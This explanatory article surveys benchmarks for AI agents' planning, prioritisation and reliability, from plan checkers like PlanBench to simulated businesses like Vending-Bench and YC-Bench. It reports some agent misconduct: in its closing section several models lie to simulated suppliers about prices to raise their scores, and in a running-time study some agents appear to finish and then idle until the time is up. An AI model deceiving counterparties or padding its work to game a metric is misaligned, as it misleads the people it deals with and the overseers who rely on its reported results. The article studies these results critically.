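# Measuring long-horizon planning and prioritisation in AI agents, and forecasting when agents will be reliable

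## What planning, prioritisation and reliability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, operate computer programs and answer customers. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmark tasks have a clear finish, and agents have improved at these quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python software, success rose from 40% to over 80% within a year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

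Far fewer benchmarks test whether an agent can plan several weeks of work, or choose which jobs to do when there isn't time for all of them. Anyone who hands a whole project to an agent needs it to do both reliably. These abilities are hard to measure partly because the usual words for them are loose. "Long", for example, has at least four meanings in writing about agents.

### The model and its scaffold

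The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the program around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

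The scaffold (many authors write "harness") is all the software around the model, which gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop it runs in. The scaffold also has to keep the prompt within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (short fragments of text) that the model can handle in one call. Every tool result makes the prompt longer. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The agent can therefore continue a task that is too long to fit in the window, provided the shorter version keeps what later steps will need.

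A benchmark score therefore reflects both a model and its scaffold, and the scaffold can matter a good deal. One scaffold, which Anthropic used for coding sessions of several hours, divided the work among three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, but that more elaborate ways of dividing up the work do not always help. The survey found no controlled comparison that separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A forecaster who extrapolates from past scores is therefore projecting the combined trend in models and scaffolds.

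### Four kinds of length

Suppose a small company that makes bicycle lamps gives an agent one week, Monday to Friday, to prepare the launch of a new lamp. The online shop needs a product page, which cannot go live until an outside laboratory has approved the safety label. That approval takes three working days. The agent must also produce a promotional video, write an announcement and answer a retailer's questions. One designer, who can spare an hour a day, has to sign off everything the public will see.

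| Kind of length | What it describes | In the lamp launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent steps | The job | Artwork, then sign-off, then laboratory, then page |
| Human working time | How much work the job is for a skilled person | Perhaps 40 hours |
| Running time | One attempt by one agent | Perhaps a few hours of computing, plus days of waiting |
| Context window | The model | Whether the record of the week fits into one call |

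Chen and colleagues use "horizon" for the number of sequential decisions or actions that a task requires. They distinguish it from context length and from memory, which is the whole system's ability to make information from one step or session available at a later one. The three vary independently. A scaffold can complete a task of many steps with a small context window by summarising as it goes, and a model with a very large window retains nothing between sessions if each one starts blank.

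METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them, and expresses an agent's time horizon as a task length in those human hours. These are easy to confuse with the hours an agent spends running. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

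A report that an agent worked for thirty hours is weak evidence about what it can do, because running time depends partly on how long the agent was asked to work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for different lengths of time. When the requested time grew 16-fold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times longer on the same task, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran only about twice as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

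The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of a task's length. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could take one each. Nothing learned on one problem is needed for another, and a mistake affects only the problem it occurs in. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. A long-horizon task is therefore one coherent job of many dependent steps that nobody can split into independent pieces. The lamp launch is a modest example, since a delay at the laboratory holds up the page.

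### Three ways to miss a launch

Planning means choosing and ordering actions in advance to reach a goal, and revising them when things change. Prioritisation means deciding which of several competing jobs gets limited time or money, and which to defer or drop. Execution means carrying out the steps. Each can sink the lamp launch:

- The agent schedules the product page for Monday and Tuesday and the label for Wednesday, and makes no allowance for the laboratory's three days. This is a failure of planning.
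- The agent knows about the three days, but spends the designer's hours on Monday and Tuesday on the video, because the marketing department keeps asking for it. The label waits. This is a failure of prioritisation.
- The agent sends off the label on Monday, as it should, but enters the wrong battery voltage on the form. The laboratory rejects it on Thursday. This is a failure of execution.

In all three cases, the page is closed on Friday. A program that checks whether a customer can place an order gives each case a zero, and a developer who sees only that score can't tell what to fix. A successful result can be just as ambiguous, because if the laboratory happens to reply within a day, the agent that overlooked the waiting time scores as well as one that planned for it.

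Planning and prioritisation overlap, since a full plan for the week would also divide up the designer's hours. A practical way to separate them is to ask whether a mistake would still matter if the designer were free all day. Working on the video would then do no harm, so it was a prioritisation mistake, but forgetting the waiting time would still ruin the launch, so that was a planning mistake.

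There is experimental evidence that these abilities come apart. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning altogether. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a word at each turn, and the model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the basic version of the test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Models that reasoned before answering did far better, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one go. Those figures are now history, but they show that a model can have a perfect plan and still fail. (By METR's standard the task is not really long-horizon, since several workers could add up parts of the list separately. It tests stamina.)

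In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. DeepSeek-V4 completed its planned steps in the declared order in 25% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 68% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The agents followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

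Some of those departures may have been sensible, because good planners revise their plans and the check counts any change of order as a departure. Still, success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when the scaffold enforced the structure of the plan. One of the enforced structures tries several plans and keeps the best, which may explain part of that gain. The models were also weak at choosing a type of plan. They did worse when they picked one for each task than they would have done using the best single type throughout.

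The evidence on prioritisation is thinner. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven to ten days of an assistant's work in each of ten scenarios, and scored separately whether the agent did useful work correctly and whether it did the work at a suitable time. The two scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.31), and agents had particular trouble deferring work that competed with the user's own. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that a competent agent can be a poor judge of what to do first.

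### Reliability and open-ended work

Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task at all, or on an average attempt. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts and across the varied tasks it is used for. An average success rate does not distinguish the two, because an agent that scores 50% may succeed every time on half of the tasks or have an even chance on each one. Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

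For a user, consistency matters more than the average success rate. People can learn which jobs to give an agent that always succeeds at some and never at others, but if it succeeds at each job only about half the time, they have to check its work every time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The measure pass^k reports this kind of figure, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts.

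In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold on each, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains could well differ elsewhere. Its consistency measure also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score.

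A task is verifiable if a program can mark its result right or wrong, for example by checking whether the lamp page accepts an order. In an open-ended task, the agent must decide what to do and when the work is good enough. "Get us ready to launch" is open-ended, even though parts of it are verifiable.

Much of the evidence about agents comes from verifiable tasks. Chen and colleagues even define a task as something with a checkable completion criterion, which excludes a large share of office work. Excluding this work probably makes agents look more capable than they are. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

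Open-ended work also has no natural end. Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as a task needed, however long it was told to work. On open-ended tasks, though, the results of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko imply that asking it to work 16 times longer made its runs about eight times longer. Automatic checks can also fail good results. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that recorded a failure when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

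### What a good benchmark would need

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, a 2023 call from a large grantmaker that went on to fund $25 million of work, asked for benchmarks that test agents on consequential real jobs. Its criteria, together with later work on measurement, give a fairly demanding list:

- The tasks must require the skill. If the designer had unlimited time, the lamp launch would not test prioritisation, however many jobs it contained.
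- Some tasks must be too hard for current agents, with easier ones leading up to them. A benchmark reaches saturation when agents solve nearly all of it, and it then no longer separates the strong ones. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its own measurements are unreliable above 16 hours of human work.
- The score must be defensible. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run as well as the final result, and a test of planning can hardly do without that.
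- There must be enough tasks and enough repeats. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed finished benchmarks to find out how soon a partial run supports the same verdict on two agents as the full set. On AppWorld 15% of the tasks were enough, on SWE-bench Verified it took 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite even 95% fell short. Very high reliability needs more still. To measure 99% success, METR (2026) estimates that a benchmark needs about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.
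- Somebody must be able to afford it. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept only ten or twenty tasks, at hundreds or thousands of dollars each, for the sake of realism. That is hard to square with METR's 300. At $1,000 a run and six runs per task, which is METR's usual number, 300 tasks cost $1.8 million for one agent at one length.
- The results must have a known relation to real work. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve collaboration. Even short tasks can resist automation: Epoch AI, a research group, observes that most emails take less than an hour to write and that people still write them, partly because real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate.

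Forecasters need such measurements because people who agree about ordinary test scores can still disagree about what AI will do. In a 2022 tournament that Open Philanthropy cites, the most and least worried participants expected nearly the same scores on two standard tests by 2030, yet their median estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 7.5% and 0.01%. A follow-up asked how likely evaluators were to find by 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The more worried group said 28% and the less worried group said 1%, so the result of such a test should lead at least one group to revise its views.

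## Setting tasks whose plans can be checked by a program

In the oldest kind of planning test, a designer writes down a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions. The agent produces a plan, and a program simulates it to check whether it reaches the goal, which leaves little room to dispute the score. Researchers tested planning software this way long before language models could attempt such tasks, and PDDL, the standard language for writing them, dates from 1998.

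### How a plan checker works

In PDDL, every action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The checker keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. It goes through the plan's actions in order, compares each one's preconditions with the list, and updates the list with the effects. The plan is invalid if a precondition is missing from the list when its action comes up, or if the goal isn't on the list at the end.

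Here is a small task from PlanBench, a benchmark for language models. A red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to have orange on top of red. The agent has one hand, which can hold one block and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose the agent proposes three steps:

| Step | Preconditions | What the checker does |
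| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Take yellow off orange | Yellow is on orange (true), nothing is on yellow (true), the hand is empty (true) | Records that the hand holds yellow and that nothing is on orange |
| 2. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table (true), nothing is on orange (true), the hand is empty (false) | Rejects the plan |
| 3. Put orange on red | Not reached | Nothing |

The agent's plan is missing the step that puts yellow down. Adding that step after the first makes the plan valid. GPT-4 solved this task in six steps because it also moved red onto the table unnecessarily. The checker accepts that plan too, because it accepts any plan that works. A designer who wants the shortest plan has to test for length separately.

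### Two early benchmarks and their later scores

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains 600 tasks about blocks and 285 about delivering packages. Some tests require a plan, while others require a new plan after an unexpected change or a verdict on an existing plan. In some versions, random strings or misleading words replace names such as "block" and "pick up". The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but it makes the tasks harder for a model that relies on familiar words. In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of the block tasks, and an earlier OpenAI model did so for 6.8%. The researchers concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change.

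That is no longer true. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks based on the International Planning Competition. In the 2026 version of their paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. These tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. PlanBench's block tasks are almost certainly too easy to separate today's best models.

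Memorised solutions probably don't explain the improvement. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, although GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the renaming. On the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming. Gemini did worse than one of the planning programs on tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 of 45 against the program's 34, and it needed far more computing power.

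*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) applies the same idea to an everyday task, planning a trip. It includes 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary passes only if it meets all of them.

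GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test tasks, and the other models passed none. It still passed only 4.4% when the researchers supplied all the information it needed, so finding the information was only part of the problem. With that information, its plans met 81% of the common-sense rules counted one at a time, but only 15% of plans met all eight. Xie and colleagues concluded that agents could not yet keep track of several constraints at once.

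TravelPlanner is now mostly solved too. *AutoRefine* (2026), a method that turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, rules and helper agents, passed 81% of 180 TravelPlanner tasks. It passed 61% without the skills, so a good deal of the result comes from the scaffold. The people who wrote the reference plans took about 12 minutes for each, so by METR's measure, planning a week's holiday is a 12-minute task.

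*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder travel benchmark, with 533 solvable tasks and 267 impossible ones. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median of the 15 agents tested was 6.6%. GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but it passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. The checker takes these needs from a fixed table of the facilities that each of 13 kinds of traveller requires. An agent could therefore choose a sensible hotel for a family and fail because it didn't guess what the table contains. Much of the remaining difficulty in TREK seems to lie in working out what people want, which is a different skill from planning.

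### Making the plans harder

Adding constraints that apply to the whole plan can make planning harder. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A travel plan needs a schedule accurate to the minute and a full list of costs. In the shopping tasks, the agent fills a cart, and choosing a more expensive item can lower the total if it makes a coupon usable. The researchers built each task backwards from a solution and adjusted the database until exactly one best answer remained.

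Code checks each travel plan against 21 points of common sense and the user's own requirements. A shopping cart must match the answer key exactly. Before the code checks a travel plan, a language model converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, so a conversion error could make a good plan fail. TravelPlanner has the same weakness.

In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 44.6% over the two kinds of task. By March, Claude 4.6 Opus led with 58.9%, according to the leaderboard on the *DeepPlanning* page by Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the benchmark. Several generations of models have come out since, so the best current score is probably higher.

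For the March version of the leaderboard, the team replaced some shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in the key. The revision raised GPT-5.2's shopping score from 54.2% to 61.4%, while its travel score stayed at 35.0%. Even a checker that scores exactly will carry any error in its answer key into the scores.

Partial scores can also be misleading. Claude 4.6 Opus did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on both partial measures for travel, yet 61.5% of its travel plans were fully correct, against 35.0% for GPT-5.2. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans. A traveller would much prefer that, because one impossible connection makes a plan about as useless as five would.

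Zhang and colleagues also went through 140 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Opus. The most common problem was that individually reasonable decisions didn't fit together, as when two activities overlapped or the agent missed the cheapest combination of items and coupons. The agent also missed limits not stated in the request, for example trying to book four people onto a flight with two seats left.

Another option is to set tasks that need longer plans. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) has 844 tasks set in a role-playing game. The agent has to defeat a monster or craft an item, which usually means gathering materials and making equipment first. It writes the whole plan as Python code before a simulator runs any of it. One score records success or failure, and a second measures partial progress. Plans average about 40 game actions at the easiest level and 937 at the hardest.

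On 180 HeroBench tasks from the nine ordinary levels, Grok-4 succeeded 91.7% of the time and GPT-5 83.9%. The hardest level requires the character to build up skills along the way, and includes attractive items that are impossible to make. At that level, Grok-4 succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-5 20%. These are 2025 models, so the benchmark may well be close to saturation now.

Action counts overstate how much planning HeroBench requires. Plans that average 663 actions contain about 39 distinct milestones, and much of the rest is repetition, such as mining more of the same ore. HeroBench also doesn't test whether an agent can revise its plan, because the agent can't change it once the simulation starts.

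*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than PlanBench, is mainly about revising plans. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, far too many to show the agent at once, so the agent has to search for tools and use what one returns to work out which it needs next. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. A program checks whether the final answer is correct and whether it came from a valid tool call, which rules out lucky guesses.

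Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the useful tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Tools that failed silently, such as one that returned "tuna" as the status of a refund, hurt performance most. Agents sometimes used such values in later steps instead of looking for another tool.

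In 72% of GPT-5.4's failed runs on the unmodified tasks, the agent made some progress, took a step that didn't help, and then never made progress again. Across the four models that the researchers examined, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs. When an agent was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring. Most models gained less than five percentage points, which is small given that the message also revealed that the answer was wrong.

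### Weak planning or a long calculation?

An agent can fail these tests because it made bad decisions or because it made a mistake in a long calculation that it had to do without tools. People disagree about which explanation fits most failures. The answer matters for forecasts because agents at work can usually write and run code, which may remove a weakness in calculation.

The Tower of Hanoi is the best-known example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The method is short, though. The player moves the smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. A model can know this method, and so have a correct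 plan, but still fail because it loses its place at move 600.

After *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), many people took failures on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that models can't really reason. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) disputes the claim that models can't get beyond six disks. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of its Tower of Hanoi tasks unaided, and 91% with a pipeline that uses PDDL. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues also suggests that such failures may not show an inability to reason, since models made mistakes in a long sum even with the plan in front of them.

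HeroBench is harder to interpret because most of what Anokhin and colleagues call planning failure could be calculation failure. They see weak planning because strong models chose the wrong equipment more often than they made mistakes in carrying out the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22% of tasks purely because of its equipment and 1% purely because of execution. But choosing equipment means comparing many combinations using a combat damage formula. Anokhin and colleagues used a search program to do this when they made the tasks, and an agent that could run code might do the same.

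That explanation doesn't work for PlanBench-XL. Its shortest solutions have at most nine calls, there is little to calculate, and the agents have tools, yet they still abandon good routes and fail to return to them. Seeing that four people won't fit into two seats doesn't require a calculator either. Length is also a weaker explanation now, because Corrêa and colleagues found that models without tools can write valid plans of several hundred steps. Even *End-to-end PDDL Planning*, which defends the models on the Tower of Hanoi, reports that they fail at constraint-satisfaction problems with or without PDDL. Travel and shopping tasks have a lot in common with those problems.

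The obvious way to test the effect of tools is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. *TravelEval* (2026) comes close by comparing Claude Code, an agent with tools, with a bare Claude model. The agent was more accurate, kept costs lower and resolved conflicts between constraints better, but it did slightly worse on the other measures. The effect of the tools remains unclear because the agent used a newer version of Claude and the comparison covered only part of the dataset.

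A new benchmark could separate calculation failures from planning failures by running each task three times: without tools, with a Python interpreter, and with a correct plan that the agent only has to carry out. If the interpreter prevents most of the failures, the problem was calculation, and if only the supplied plan does, the problem was planning. Until someone runs this test, the best interpretation is that the Tower of Hanoi and HeroBench mostly test calculation, PlanBench-XL tests choosing and recovering, and DeepPlanning mixes the two.

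### What a plan checker leaves out

When a program checks the plans, the same plan always gets the same score. The designer can raise the difficulty by adding blocks, days or broken tools, and can generate new tasks that no model has seen. Repeat runs need only the agent's computing time, so it is feasible to run even the 300 tasks per length that METR would want for measuring very high reliability.

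A drawback of these tasks is that the designer does part of the planning. To turn the lamp launch into one, the designer would have to write down that the product page needs the laboratory's approval and that approval takes three days. The agent that forgot about the waiting time would then find it in its instructions, or in a database that it knows it should search. The rules also stay fixed. Even in PlanBench-XL, where tools break, the goal stays the same from the first turn to the last.

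This limits how useful the scores are for forecasting. *AutoRefine* reached 81% on TravelPlanner, compared with GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6%, but a forecaster can infer little from that gap about when agents will handle jobs whose rules nobody has written down. The tests are more useful as a minimum requirement. An agent that often fails to plan a trip when every flight and price is in a database is unlikely to manage a launch reliably.

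Finally, the agent never has to decide what to drop, because the designers made sure that every solvable task has a plan that satisfies all the constraints. TREK's 267 impossible tasks come closest to a real conflict, but the agent earns credit on them by refusing and giving the right reason. A human assistant who found that a trip was over budget would suggest leaving out a night or taking a cheaper flight. To test that judgement, a benchmark needs jobs that compete for the same time or money, as in tests with clashing deadlines or in simulated businesses.

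## Setting tasks inside a simulated business

Several benchmarks put an agent in charge of a small firm for months of simulated time. The agent can see its bank balance, stock and emails, but not the formulas that determine how many customers buy. These benchmarks have no written correct plan and normally score the agent by the money left at the end, so it has to work out which suppliers, customers and contracts are worth its time.

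### A day at the vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. A typical day goes like this:

1. In the morning, the agent receives a list of the previous day's sales and any new emails.
2. It checks its bank balance and its storeroom. Cola is running low, so it emails an order to a wholesaler. A separate language model writes the wholesaler's replies, and the goods arrive a few days later.
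3. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker on the spot, to refill the machine, collect the cash and change some prices.
4. It saves notes, because its prompt holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history.
5. It ends the day, and the simulator calculates the sales.

Suppose the machine would normally sell ten cans of cola at $2.00, and each 1% added to the price cuts sales by 1.5%. The agent charges $2.40, 20% more, so demand falls by 30% to seven cans. Rain cuts demand by another fifth, to 5.6, which the simulator rounds to six. But the agent put only four cans in the machine, so it sells four. The next morning the agent can see that the cola sold out, but not how many sales it lost to the higher price, to the rain and to the empty slot.

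Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original test, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, of about 18 days, the agent tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, wrongly concluded that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account kept being charged the $2 fee. Every model broke down in some runs. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that limited memory caused them.

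Strong agents now rarely collapse in that way. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The best agents work steadily all year and find goods at low prices, so scores now depend largely on how well an agent buys.

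### Too many contracts at once

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a start-up with $200,000, eight employees and a payroll that grows with every completed contract. Completing contracts for one of the six clients builds that client's trust, which can halve the work on its later contracts, but slightly weakens trust with the other clients. About a third of the clients are traps, and the work on their contracts at least triples once the agent has accepted them.

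Employees who work on two contracts give half their time to each. Suppose the whole team completes 270 units of work a day, and the agent is offered two contracts of 1,200 units each. Each is due eight days after the agent accepts it. If the agent takes one contract at a time, the team needs about four and a half days for each and meets both deadlines. If it accepts both on the first morning, the team finishes both late, after about nine days. At $6,000 per contract, accepting both at once means the agent pays $4,200 in penalties instead of earning $12,000.

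He and colleagues tested 12 models in April 2026, with three runs each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished above their starting capital, and Opus had the highest average, $1.27 million. Seven models ended below $200,000 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 most clearly took on too much work. In one run it wrote down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four contracts on the next turn without inspecting them. It averaged 7.2 contracts at once and went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

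The instructions may be partly to blame, since they told every agent to run several contracts at once "when possible" and to start a second one before letting time pass. The three best models averaged only 1.5 to 2.5 contracts at a time, so YC-Bench partly measures whether an agent abandons advice that turns out to be bad.

Trap clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent's notes listed no clients to avoid. Good notes didn't always prevent bad decisions. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was running out of money, then accepted a contract from a client whose jobs it had failed every time. Gemini 3 Flash took almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 trap contracts and failed all of them, but never went bankrupt and averaged $394,000, far more than Sonnet.

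### Investments that pay back late

A badly chosen price in Vending-Bench affects the next day's sales, so the agent soon sees a sign that something is wrong. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a business where such signs come much later. The agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It pays for advertising and product development weeks before they bring in subscriptions. Meanwhile, competitors raise customers' expectations, and the agent has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, support requests and social media posts.

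In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early and repeatedly chose to wait, and its best run ended with only $71,000. Protecting cash this way meant giving up the investments that would have paid the bills later, though the instinct is sensible in a struggling firm.

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Average days survived |
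| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu rank models by their best run, and these were the top four of 16. That ranking favours erratic agents. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second even though its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, and a company's owner would get only one run. No model in the table was both profitable and dependable. Qwen never went bankrupt, but it lost most of its starting money even in its best run.

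The two simulations also rank models differently. Fable 5 averaged only about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. The models ran in different scaffolds and possibly with different amounts of reasoning, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, a forecaster shouldn't treat either score as a measure of general business sense.

Other researchers have applied the design to different kinds of shop. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark about running vending machines at several sites, lists RetailBench, which simulates a single supermarket, and several simulations of online shops. Most of these simulations score the agent mainly on the money it makes.

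In *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, the whole task is to discover hidden rules. Agents explore three artificial environments, averaging more than 400 tool calls per run in the longest version, and score much lower than people. In a simulated business, by contrast, learning the rules helps only if the agent then spends its money and time better.

### Is this prioritisation?

Simulated businesses come closer to testing prioritisation than plan checkers do, because the agent can't satisfy everyone and has to decide what to give up, with no predefined right answer. In YC-Bench, eight employees can't serve every client well, and working for one client loses some trust with the rest. The best three models concentrated on one or two clients early in the year, while weaker ones spread their work around and never built enough trust to reduce that work much.

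The results still reflect other skills besides prioritisation. Of Sonnet's failed contracts, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. By the test from the lamp launch, that looks like a prioritisation failure, because the mistake would have done no harm with unlimited staff. But Sonnet had written down the correct rule and ignored it, which is closer to a failure of execution. Its repeated work for trap clients had a different cause, since it never recorded the pattern in its notes.

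### What a final balance hides

The final balances are very little help in identifying these causes. Sonnet and Grok each went bankrupt in two of three runs, but they need nearly opposite corrections. Sonnet took on too much work, while Grok did too little and left one contract unfinished for 81 days.

Early decisions also have an outsized effect on the balance. In YC-Bench, a gap between strong and weak models had appeared after about 60 days, because each early success makes later work easier. An agent that happens to choose an honest client in its first week may benefit for the rest of the year, and one unlucky choice can do lasting damage. Because the hundreds of decisions in a run affect one another, a whole simulated year is statistically closer to a single observation than to hundreds of independent ones.

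That makes three runs very few. Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million in YC-Bench and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. One of the Opus runs ended at $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. A fourth run might change the ranking:

- If it ended at $750,000 again, the Opus average would fall to $1.14 million, and GLM-5 would take the lead.
- If it ended at $1.53 million, the Opus average would rise to about $1.34 million.

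The standard error of the Opus average, which is the typical error from having so few runs, is at least $260,000, more than four times the gap between the top two models. He et al. gave every model the same three versions of the simulated market and found similar differences between models in each. This makes the large gap between Opus and Sonnet, which averaged $103,000, fairly convincing, but it doesn't show which of the top two is better.

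More runs would be affordable here. If other models' results vary about as much as Opus's, 18 runs per model would reduce the margin of error on the difference between two models to roughly $300,000. At $86 each, the 18 runs for Opus would cost about $1,550. Vending-Bench 2 is more expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so 18 runs would cost nearly $15,000.

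Counting bankruptcies would be more useful for judging reliability than averaging balances, but three runs are too few for either. An agent that survives half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving all three. All of CEO-Bench's main runs also use the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so its results don't show whether Fable 5 would still lead under different market conditions.

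### Winning by the simulator's rules

A high balance can also come from behaviour that wouldn't work, or wouldn't be welcome, in a real firm. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier, itself a language model, matched the invented price. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Savings from lying raise the final balance as much as savings from honest negotiation, but a real wholesaler might be harder to fool and a real employer might object.

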